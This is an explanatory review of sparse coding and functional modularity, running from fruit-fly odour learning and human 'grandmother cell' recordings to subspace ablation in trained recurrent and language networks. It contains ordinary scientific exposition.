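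Whether a sparse code is best may depend on what the animal has to learn. In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues discuss the granule cells of the cerebellum. Theorists have long proposed that these cells use a sparse code, which is optimal for learning to tell random stimuli apart. More recent recordings, however, have found dense activity in them. Much of what an animal learns, such as how to control a movement, also involves smoothly varying inputs rather than random ones, and similar inputs call for similar responses.

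### Making a fly's odour code less sparse

None of this evidence shows what happens to an animal when its code becomes less sparse. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested this in fruit flies in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*. In the fly's brain, projection neurons carry odour signals to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, the main site of odour memories. Many projection neurons respond to most odours. Kenyon cells are much more selective, and only about 5–10% of them respond to any one odour. Each half of the brain also has one APL neuron, whose branches extend throughout the mushroom body.

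Lin and colleagues first studied how the APL neuron affects the code, using a mutant protein that stops a neuron from passing on its signals at 32 °C but not at about 22 °C. When they blocked the output of all the Kenyon cells, those cells responded more strongly to odours, which suggested inhibitory feedback. Blocking one class of Kenyon cell at a time had little or no effect, so the feedback appears to combine activity from all the classes. They also found that Kenyon cells excite the APL neuron, directly or through other cells, and that it inhibits them in return. When they blocked the APL neuron's output and presented seven odours, population sparseness fell and the patterns for different odours became more alike.

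For the behavioural test, Lin and colleagues chose one pair of similar odours and one dissimilar pair. The similar odours were mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar odours were the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, which excites the fly's smell receptors only weakly. Imaging showed that blocking the APL neuron made the patterns for the two mixtures broader and more correlated, but did not broaden the pattern for δ-decalactone or make it more like that for the 4:1 mixture.

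A genetic method with a random outcome put the heat-sensitive protein into both APL neurons in some flies, into one in others and into neither in the rest. The flies were otherwise genetically alike, and the experimenter learned a fly's group only by dissecting its brain afterwards. The team tested 694 flies, each alone in a five-centimetre chamber with a different odour entering at each end. They measured how long the fly spent on each side, then exposed it to the 4:1 mixture for a minute while giving it electric shocks. Five minutes later they offered the original choice again. The score was the increase in the share of time the fly spent with the odour not paired with shocks.

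| Odours to tell apart | 21 °C (APL neurons working) | 32 °C (both APL neurons blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 and 1:4 mixtures | no impairment | impaired |
| 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone | no impairment | no impairment |

The table compares flies that had the protein in both APL neurons with flies that had it in neither, at the same temperature, with 16 to 55 flies in each group. The protein's effect differed between the two temperatures for the similar odours (P = 0.0012) but not for the dissimilar odours (P = 0.53), on which flies with and without the protein both scored lower in the heat. The effect of blocking also depended on the odour pair (P = 0.009). Flies with only one blocked APL neuron were slightly worse at telling the similar odours apart, but the difference was not statistically significant.

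Flies with the APL neuron blocked could therefore still smell, move and learn to avoid an odour, but they had difficulty keeping the memory of one mixture from applying to the other, as the memory argument predicts. However, blocking the neuron simultaneously made the Kenyon cells' responses larger, increased the number of cells that responded and made the response patterns more alike. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an effect unrelated to sparse coding could have caused the impairment. To rule this out, they would have had to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells while varying the size and similarity of the sets, which was not technically possible at the time.

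Their results partly separate the effects of the three changes. The 4:1 mixture was the punished odour in both tasks, and blocking broadened its pattern in both, yet the flies had trouble only when the other odour's pattern had become similar to it. Greater overlap therefore explains the trouble better than breadth alone, and Lin and colleagues conclude that sparseness matters only insofar as it keeps patterns distinct.

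The team also tried a weaker intervention, reducing the APL neuron's production of GABA, the chemical it uses to inhibit other cells. Responses grew modestly in part of the mushroom body, but population sparseness did not change. In preliminary tests with a less specific version of this method, flies could still learn to tell the similar mixtures apart. Larger responses are therefore not necessarily harmful, although these were much smaller than those after a full block.

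In the fly's mushroom body, feedback inhibition from the APL neuron keeps Kenyon cell activity sparse. Blocking APL made flies worse at learning to tell similar odours apart but didn't impair learning with dissimilar ones. Sparseness there is therefore more than a by-product of selective cells. APL inhibits Kenyon cells throughout the mushroom body whatever the odour, so it isn't a specialist in similar odours, but distinguishing them depends more on its inhibition. These findings don't necessarily extend to V1, where the evidence for a similar process is much weaker.

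### Sparse and selective cells from random wiring

A code can serve memory well without having parts with separate functions. Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, shows this with a simplified model of the locust's odour system. About 800 projection neurons connect to 50,000 Kenyon cells, and each possible connection exists with a probability of one half. A Kenyon cell fires if enough of the projection neurons connected to it fire at once (about 100, according to recordings from locusts).

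Suppose an odour activates 180 projection neurons. A typical Kenyon cell receives input from about 90 of them and stays silent, but by chance about 8% of the cells receive input from at least 100, and these fire. Another odour activates a different set of projection neurons and so a largely different set of Kenyon cells. Any two Kenyon cells differ, on average, in 400 of their 800 possible connections, the largest average difference that random wiring can produce. Jortner therefore considers a connection probability of one half especially good for keeping patterns distinct.

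The same arithmetic shows why such a system needs something like the APL neuron. Increasing the number of active projection neurons from 160 to 200 would raise the share of Kenyon cells that reach the threshold from about one in a thousand to more than half. Inhibition that grows with total activity can keep that share low when an odour is strong.

Each of these model cells responds to only a few odours, those that happen to excite enough of its randomly assigned inputs. These odours need not have anything else in common, such as a similar smell or the same importance to the animal.

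## Why sparseness cannot identify functional modules

In Jortner's randomly wired model, no group of Kenyon cells has its own function. A different network with the same sparseness could consist entirely of groups that each have their own function. Measures of sparseness depend only on how many units respond and how strongly, not on which units respond together or how the rest of the network uses their output, so they cannot distinguish these two networks.

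### What counts as a functional module

A functional module is a part of a system whose removal impairs one function and largely spares the others. Suppose an experimenter silences a set of units and measures how much performance drops on two functions, A and B. The set is a functional module for A, relative to B, if the drop is large for A and close to zero for B. Researchers have to decide what counts as large. If another set is a module for B relative to A, the two results form a double dissociation, which is the usual, though limited, evidence for separate parts.

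The psychologist Saul Sternberg (1999) uses a more general version of this idea. He counts parts of a mental process as modules if experimenters can modify them separately, so that one factor changes part A but not part B and another changes B but not A. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, Sternberg (2003) distinguishes modules of mental processes, neural processes, the brain and the mind. A stage of a mental process could pass the test even if no particular group of neurons carried it out, whereas the set M above is part of the network itself.

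An anatomical cluster is a group of units with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether such clusters become functional modules. They built networks from two halves, each densely connected within itself, that had to communicate to solve a two-part task, and varied the number of connections between the halves. The halves specialized only when these connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, both halves contributed to both parts. Three measures of specialization gave roughly the same result. Béna and Goodman conclude that a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to show how it divides into functional modules.

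A co-activation cluster is a group of units that tend to be active for the same inputs, such as the blocks into which Zhang and colleagues regrouped a language model's units. Researchers can find these clusters from recordings alone. To score how well a network divides into clusters, they often use a measure from network science called modularity, or Q, which is the share of links that fall inside the groups minus the share expected there by chance. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q separately for structural and functional organization, using connection weights for the structural score. A high Q describes how the links are arranged but doesn't show what would happen if a group were removed.

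In philosophy and psychology, "module" often refers to Jerry Fodor's 1983 account of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists Fodor's nine features, including speed, mandatory operation, a fixed neural architecture and informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows, so two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to a person who has measured them. One feature, characteristic and specific breakdown patterns, comes close to the ablation test. A functional module doesn't need the other eight, since it may be slow or use information from the whole network. In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) complain that critics of modular theories of the mind tend to miss functional specialization, the main reason for proposing modules.

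### Shuffling the table

The table of responses has a row for each unit and a column for each stimulus. Shuffling the entries within one column reassigns the responses to that stimulus among the units. This does not change the population sparseness for that stimulus, because the formula for S uses only the sum of the responses and the sum of their squares, neither of which depends on their order. Shuffling every column independently therefore leaves every population sparseness value unchanged.

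Similarly, shuffling each row separately leaves every unit's lifetime sparseness unchanged, because the unit keeps the same set of responses but gives them to different stimuli.

Either kind of shuffle can destroy all grouping. If two units always responded to the same stimuli, they will respond together only by chance after the columns are shuffled. The argument also applies to kurtosis, the Gini index and the fraction of active units, because they ignore order too. It also holds for networks trained with a penalty that keeps their activity sparse.

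Shuffling the responses to each stimulus among units usually changes lifetime sparseness, and shuffling each unit's responses among stimuli usually changes population sparseness. Measuring both therefore gives more information than measuring one, but still not enough to identify modules. Suppose unit 2 responds to stimulus s but not t, and unit 5 responds to t but not s. If we swap these responses, so that unit 2 responds to t and unit 5 to s, each unit still responds to as many stimuli as before, and each stimulus still activates as many units. If units are either on or off, a series of such swaps can break up every group without changing any value of either measure.

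### Eight units and two tasks

Two hypothetical networks each have eight units and perform two tasks, A and B. Each task has four stimuli, and every stimulus activates two units with a strength of 1.

| Stimulus | Units active in network 1 | Units active in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |
| A2 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 |
| A3 | 3, 4 | 3, 7 |
| A4 | 4, 1 | 4, 8 |
| B1 | 5, 6 | 1, 6 |
| B2 | 6, 7 | 2, 7 |
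| B3 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| B4 | 8, 5 | 4, 5 |

In both networks, each stimulus activates two of the eight units, so the fraction in the formula for S is 1/4 and S is (1 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/8), or 0.857. Each unit also responds to two of the eight stimuli, so every lifetime value is 0.857 too. Shuffling either the columns alone or the rows alone could turn network 1 into network 2.

Suppose the output for each stimulus depends on its active units in the table. Silencing units 1–4 in network 1 leaves all four A stimuli with no active units and does not affect the B stimuli. Silencing units 5–8 does the reverse. Network 1 therefore has two functional modules. Real networks sometimes develop such modules without being designed to. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites image-recognition networks that learned to recognize both faces and objects and split into one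 subnetwork for each.

In network 2, silencing units 1–4 removes one of the two active units for every stimulus in both tasks, so A and B lose the same amount of activity. Silencing any other set of units also affects both tasks equally in this respect, because each unit is active for one A stimulus and one B stimulus. The table does not describe the output stage, which determines whether one remaining active unit is enough for a correct response.

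A lesion can still impair one task more than the other. If one active unit is enough for a correct response, silencing units 1, 3, 5 and 7 abolishes the responses to A1 and A3 but to none of the B stimuli, though the experimenter would have to silence all eight units to abolish task A completely. If a correct response needs both of the units active for a stimulus, abolishing task A also abolishes the responses to at least half of the B stimuli. So even the full table of activity does not determine a lesion's effect.

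Random shuffling almost never preserves the two groups. If each stimulus activates a random pair of units, the chance that every A stimulus activates only units 1–4 and every B stimulus only units 5–8 is (3/14)⁸, or about four in a million.

### The same recordings with a different output

A researcher can distinguish networks 1 and 2 by looking at which units respond together. If two units are linked whenever a stimulus activates both, each network has eight links. In network 1, all eight links fall within the groups 1–4 and 5–8, where half would be expected to fall by chance, so Q is 0.5. In network 2, the best grouping gives a Q of 0.28. A clustering program that maximizes Q would still report groups in network 2, such as units 1, 4 and 5, although these have no special connection to either task.

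But the clusters in network 1 are functional modules only because the output depends on them. Suppose a third network has the same eight units with the same activity, plus four unrecorded copies of units 1–4. The copies receive the same inputs as the originals, and they alone drive the output for task A. Units 1–4 still respond sparsely and only to A, and they still form a perfect co-activation cluster. An observer could still use them to tell which A stimulus was present, but silencing them has no effect on task A.

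In a brain, the copies could be cells that the electrodes missed. In a language model, researchers often study one layer at a time, and the residual stream carries the results of earlier layers past it. The activity in the chosen layer may then duplicate information that reaches the output by another route.

Co-activation clusters are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for modules, provided that researchers then silence them. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) takes this approach with an artificial network trained on five tasks. The researchers sorted units into clusters by their activity, and some clusters appeared to be shared between tasks while others appeared specialized. They then held each cluster at zero throughout every trial and measured how often the network completed a trial and how often its completed choices were correct. Using both measures helps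 distinguish a network that chooses badly from one that no longer responds.

### Mixed selectivity

Network 1 has modules made of specialized units, but a network can also have modules when none of its units are specialized. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. These neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. One of them might fire most for a red shape when the animal has to remember it, and less when the animal only has to compare it with another shape.

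Mixing can be useful if it is nonlinear, meaning that the response is more than a sum of separate effects. Suppose x is 1 when a shape is red, y is 1 when a second rule applies, both are otherwise 0, and the animal should respond when exactly one of them is 1. Comparing a weighted sum of x and y with a threshold cannot give the right answer in all four cases. Adding a third unit that is active only when both x and y are 1 makes this possible, because the weighted sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when the animal should respond and 0 when it should not.

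It is less certain how common such mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex and others that responded only to number or only to the animal's decision. The population as a whole represented the decision in the same low-dimensional subspace (a small set of directions in activity space) for different numbers.

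If most units are mixed, silencing any group of them is likely to impair several tasks, but their computations may still be separable. For example, we can pair unit 1 of network 1 with unit 5, unit 2 with unit 6, and so on, and replace each pair's activities, x and y, with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. This combines a rotation with a reflection, so it loses no information, and the output stage can compensate for it.

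Stimulus A1, which used to activate units 1 and 2, now gives units 1, 2, 5 and 6 an activity of 0.71 each. Stimulus B1 gives units 1 and 2 an activity of 0.71 and units 5 and 6 an activity of −0.71. Every unit is now equally active in both tasks, apart from the sign. Four units are active for each stimulus instead of two, and S, calculated from absolute values, falls from 0.857 to 0.571.

Changing the axes altered S, but the two tasks are as separable as before. In task A, the two units of a pair always have equal activities, while in task B they always have opposite ones. Subtracting each pair's average from both of its units therefore removes all activity in task A and changes nothing in task B. The module still exists, but as a subspace that involves all eight units.

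### Networks trained on many tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found signs of this kind of hidden structure in recurrent networks trained on 15 tasks. Units in a recurrent network feed back onto one another, so activity evolves over time. One task required the network to store the direction of a stimulus and respond in that direction after a delay, while another required it to respond in the opposite direction.

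Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each period of each task. In networks whose units could not have negative activity, most of this variation was low, and the units formed clusters that varied in the same periods. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response, while silencing another affected tasks that required a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. These clusters were functional modules for steps that several tasks shared, so a researcher who expected one module per task would have grouped the units incorrectly.

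The design did not force the networks to develop modules, since any unit could connect to any other and training did not reward modularity. However, Driscoll and colleagues caution that their method sets the boundaries between clusters somewhat arbitrarily, and in some lesions they silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

In networks that used tanh, an activation function with values from −1 to 1, the table of variation was not sparse. Driscoll and colleagues still found similar relationships between task periods and concluded that these networks also had clusters, "simply not aligned to unit axes". Their explanation is that computations that might interfere with one another need to occupy orthogonal subspaces. Two patterns of activity are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. If no entry is negative, this can happen only if no unit is active in both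 patterns. With negative values, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both units. Separate computations can therefore share units when activity can be negative, but preventing negative activity can push them into separate units.

### Three levels of modularity

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this explanation with ablation. They distinguish three levels of modularity by how much an experimenter must transform the activity to separate two functions.

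Unit-level modularity requires separate sets of units to support the two functions. Orthogonal modularity allows a rotation first, as in the altered version of network 1. Linear modularity also allows stretching and shearing, but limits how much more the transformation may stretch one direction than another. For example, suppose task A uses the direction (1, 0) and task B uses (1, 1). No rotation gives each task its own axis, because the directions are 45 degrees apart. But any state (u, v) equals (u − v) times the first direction plus v times the second, so setting the first term to zero removes A and leaves B intact. Unit-level modularity implies orthogonal modularity, which implies linear modularity.

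In all three cases, the method multiplies the network's state h by a matrix Q (unrelated to the clustering score) and divides the result into three parts, one for each of the two tasks and a remainder. Saha and colleagues trained the matrix so that each task's part was enough to produce that task's correct answers. On new trials, they set one part to zero at every time step, transformed the state back and let the computation continue. The training objective rewarded sufficiency, but it did not require that removing one task's part impair only that task.

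They score the result with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own part is ablated, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when the other task's part is ablated. The index is the smaller of s₁ and s₂ minus the larger of c₁ and c₂. In network 1, ablating units 1–4 and units 5–8 separately gives an index of 1 − 0 = 1. If each ablation harms both tasks equally, the index is 0.

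Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh and others softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive.

| Activation function | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
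| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores ranked units by how much more their activity varied in one task than in the other. In the softplus networks, 74% of units were specialized by this measure, and ablating them produced a strong double dissociation. In the tanh networks, 30% of units still looked specialized, but ablating the selected units impaired the other task so much that the dissociation index was zero. Searching for a better way to assign the units raised the index only to 0.08. Rotating the activity first raised it to 0.37, which supports Driscoll and colleagues' explanation.

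A score of 0.73 is fairly high, because the index can't go much above 0.8 unless ablation makes the network systematically wrong. The network's response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be right about 20% of the time. The tanh scores show a real but incomplete separation.

The linear score for softplus should not be lower than the orthogonal one, because every rotation is also an allowed linear transformation. The difference probably comes from the search, which can miss the best matrix. The program chose between saved versions of the matrix by adding up the intended drops in accuracy and ignoring unintended ones. The linear scores in the table may also be somewhat optimistic, because they are the highest that Saha and colleagues obtained across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried.

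### Could the search find modules anywhere?

There are infinitely many ways to divide a 256-dimensional space into subspaces, so a flexible search might separate any two tasks in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways, first by applying the linear method to tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing the same two with a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these tasks never exceeded about 0.05 with either activation function.

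They ran more direct controls on ten tanh networks trained on a different task. Each network received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which of the two to report. Sorting or rotating the units gave an index near zero, but a linear transformation separated the two functions:

| Part ablated | Accuracy for motion | Accuracy for colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
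| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so ablating the motion subspace removed nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion. The smaller of the two intended drops is 31.4 percentage points and the larger of the two collateral drops is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28.

For each learned transformation, Saha and colleagues also tried 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index for the random transformations was 0.0009. When they retrained the transformations with the correct answers shuffled, it was 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real answers in the same comparison. So flexibility alone does not explain the dissociations in these networks. Ablating the remainder impairs both judgements by about 15 percentage points (last row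 of the table), so the networks also don't divide neatly into a motion module and a colour module.

### Ablation in recurrent networks, retrieval in vision and language

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues extend the claim to vision and language models, writing that content separates from style, and syntax from semantics, "under subspace ablation". But they performed ablations only on the recurrent networks. For the other models, they tested whether similar items lie close together in each subspace.

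For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours. With linear transformations, neighbours in the image model Swin-Base shared an image's style 16.1 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and its content 5.3 times as often in the content subspace as in the style subspace. When the researchers only sorted the units into two sets, both ratios were close to 1. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family, style was hard to retrieve from any subspace.

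The language experiment used sentences with the same meaning but different words, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words and meanings. The score was the difference in retrieval accuracy between the appropriate subspace and the other, divided by the accuracy of the appropriate one. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, sorting the units gave a score of zero for both syntax and semantics when only the nearest neighbour was considered. A linear transformation raised the score to 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for semantics.

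These results show that information about the two properties is available in different subspaces, but not that the model depends on one subspace to recognize objects and on another to recognize textures. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion and describe testing behaviour after removing a subspace as a natural next step.

A direction in a network's activity can predict a feature of the stimulus even when the network doesn't need that direction to judge the feature. In experiments on motion and colour, a standard regression method found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength. Removing that direction changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

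The controls for the vision models have the same limit. The method found no separation when the content and style labels were randomly shuffled. It also did not separate a handwritten digit's identity from the rest of the image's content, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit. These tests make it unlikely that the method produces a separation between arbitrary labels. But content and style are real properties of the images, and even an untrained network might preserve both in a form that a linear transformation could separate. Comparing trained and untrained models would show how much of the separation comes from learning.

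Whether modules consist of units or subspaces also determines what kind of damage can reveal them. A stroke destroys cells, so it can impair one function selectively only if the cells in the damaged area contribute mainly to that function. If a direction of activity involves every cell in the area, a stroke cannot remove only that direction. In an artificial network, an experimenter who knows the transformation can remove it selectively by changing a few numbers at each step.

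## Selective units and what they are for

In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, 30% of units looked specialized for one of two tasks, but ablating them did not selectively impair one task. Selective units can be misleading in brains too, and neuroscientists have argued about one extreme kind, the grandmother cell, for decades.

A unit's response can be sparse or selective without being both. A unit that responds only to a spider, a teapot and a bridge out of 100 pictures has a sparse response but no obvious category. A unit that responds to every face and no houses is highly selective, but its response isn't sparse if half of the pictures are faces. A grandmother cell would stand for one thing. It would respond to your grandmother in any picture, and perhaps to her name, but not to anybody else. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the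 neuroscientists Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin in the 1960s.

### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known candidates for selective units come from eight people with epilepsy, in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used fine wires on the electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

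In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that made at least one unit respond, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing in later sessions. These sessions used about 89 pictures on average, each shown six times for one second. A unit counted as responding if it fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its activity exceeded its average background level by five standard deviations.

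Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name.

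Some units respond to both a face and a written name, which similar shapes or colours can't explain. In one patient, a recording site responded to the Sydney Opera House, the Baha'i Temple and the words "Sydney Opera". The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what they believed the building to be.

The 51 units cannot be used to estimate how common such cells are, because the researchers mostly chose pictures that had already produced a response. About two thirds of the 993 units were "multi-units", meaning that one wire picked up several cells at once. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject the idea that each cell stands for one thing. They note that some units responded to more than one person or object, and that a half-hour session can cover only a tiny share of possible stimuli. They would also have been unlikely to find effective pictures so quickly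 if each cell responded to only one thing.

Eight of the 51 units responded to two people or things, though six of these were multi-units. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, a cell responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain.

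### What a small set of pictures implies

We can make the argument about finding effective pictures quickly more precise. Suppose a person recognizes 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A session with 42 units and 88 pictures tests 3,696 unit-picture pairs, so we would expect about 0.18 responses per session (3,696/20,000), or one response every five or six sessions. In the actual recordings, about 16 pictures per session produced a response in at least one unit.

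In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used such recordings to estimate *a*, the fraction of all the things a person knows to which a cell responds. If the pictures are independent tests, the probability that a unit responds to s of S pictures is

C(S, s) aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

and C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then makes the probability density of each value proportional to this expression. For a unit that responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely value of *a* is 1% and the mean is 2/102, or about 2%.

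For a unit that responds to none of the 100 pictures, the mean is still 1/102, or about 1%. A hundred such units would each give this estimate, although their combined data suggest a much lower value. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed each session as a whole, using the number of units that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that produced at least one response.

Across 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, the mean estimate of *a*, the fraction of things a cell responds to, was 0.54% with a threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, then at 0.54% each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A cell that responds to one picture out of 88 therefore probably responds to dozens of other things the patient wasn't shown. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons,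 each picture activates about 5 million of them.

The calculation assumes that all cells have the same *a*, which doesn't quite fit the data. At 0.54%, an average session should have about 16 responsive units, but the researchers found 7.9. The number of effective pictures was close to the prediction (16.4 compared with 17.9), so fewer cells than expected responded, each to more pictures. Some of the silent cells may have had another function, and leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%. But electrodes miss many silent cells, and the patients already knew many of the people and places in the pictures, which may have produced more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore consider their estimate an upper bound.

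The figure of 50 to 150 things also depends on what the cells track. Waydo and colleagues consider the possibility that the cells signal whether something is familiar or recent. If the system tracks only 200 things at a time, 0.54% of them is about one thing per cell. Each picture would still activate millions of cells.

### Can one cell code for one thing?

Local codes are also called localist codes. In a distributed code, by contrast, each thing activates many units and each unit helps represent many things. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended localist codes in 2009, and Plaut and McClelland replied the next year in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*.

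The grandmother cell hypothesis that Bowers defends in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* is more modest than its critics often assume. It covers only familiar people, objects and words. Bowers therefore rejects a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao as evidence against it, because they looked in monkeys for cells that responded to individual unfamiliar human faces. A grandmother cell may also respond weakly to similar things, as long as it identifies its own category by firing above some threshold. A second response therefore doesn't settle the question that matters to Bowers, which is whether the cell "codes for more than one thing". On this view, the very selective cells that researchers have found are compatible with localist codes.

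Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They use a model of reading that has a unit for each word, connected to units for its letters. The input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur* and partly activates the one for *blue*. The model's knowledge that *time* is a word is stored only in the connections of the *time* unit, and removing that unit removes the knowledge. They conclude that Bowers's claim is about where knowledge is stored, but his evidence is about activity. Many units can be active whether the knowledge is stored in one unit's connections or spread across many, so recordings alone can't show how it is stored.

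They also question the evidence from selective cells. In one study, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. A localist could say the other neurons stand for faces the researchers did not show, but the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland call this a mistake, because *a* is the fraction of distinct things that a cell responds to. If each cell stood for one thing and *a* were at least 0.2%, there could be at most 500 things, which they consider far too few. This argument is strong if the cells store what a person can recognize. It is weaker if the cells track a few hundred recent or familiar things, but then the cells are also poor evidence for how the brain recognizes faces.

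Bowers also assumes that distributed theories predict dense activity and units that are hard to interpret. Plaut and McClelland reply that their approach makes no such prediction, because networks learn different codes for different tasks. Activity tends to be dense when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser when they need different ones, as in recognizing faces. They also distinguish the number of active units from the similarity of the things that activate a given unit. For example, a cell in a rat's hippocampus can fire in only a small part of each of two similar environments, but in completely different places.

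Their main objection concerns what counts as one thing. Bowers can recognize this morning's toast although he has never seen that slice, so a toast unit would have to stand for a class. But toast comes from different breads and may have butter, jam or Marmite on it. A localist can add units for narrower classes, but wherever he stops, some differences that matter will be lost. If every slice gets its own unit, recognizing a new slice depends on the units for many old ones, and the code is no longer localist.

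Bowers replied that McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the details of each flower may come from cells active at all levels of the visual system. This answers the objection about recognizing tulips, but it means that a distributed code represents each tulip's appearance.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that localist and distributed codes lie on a continuum and recommend measuring sparseness instead. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, calls a cell localist if its activity can be interpreted without knowing what other cells are doing. His evidence includes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients saw two superimposed pictures and tried to make one clearer by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the pictures according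 to the firing of four selective neurons, and the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This shows that the neurons carried usable information, but the computer used that information, so the experiment doesn't show how the rest of the brain uses it.

Plaut and McClelland's example suggests that removing the unit is a better test. Nobody removed the cells in these patients, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The researchers suspect that the cells help form long-term memories.

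### Training networks to be less selective

In artificial networks, researchers can change selectivity itself. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this with networks that classify images, using an index from earlier work by Morcos and colleagues (2018):

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has an SI of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with a low index can still be informative. With ten classes, a unit that has an activity of 1 for five of them and 0 for the others has an SI of 0.38, but its activity rules out half the classes.

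Leavitt and Morcos added the average index to the cost that training minimizes:

cost = classification loss − α × average SI

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and increases selectivity when α is positive. The output layer was left out, since each unit there has to be selective for its own class.

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
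|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20-fold | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | fell by about 1% |

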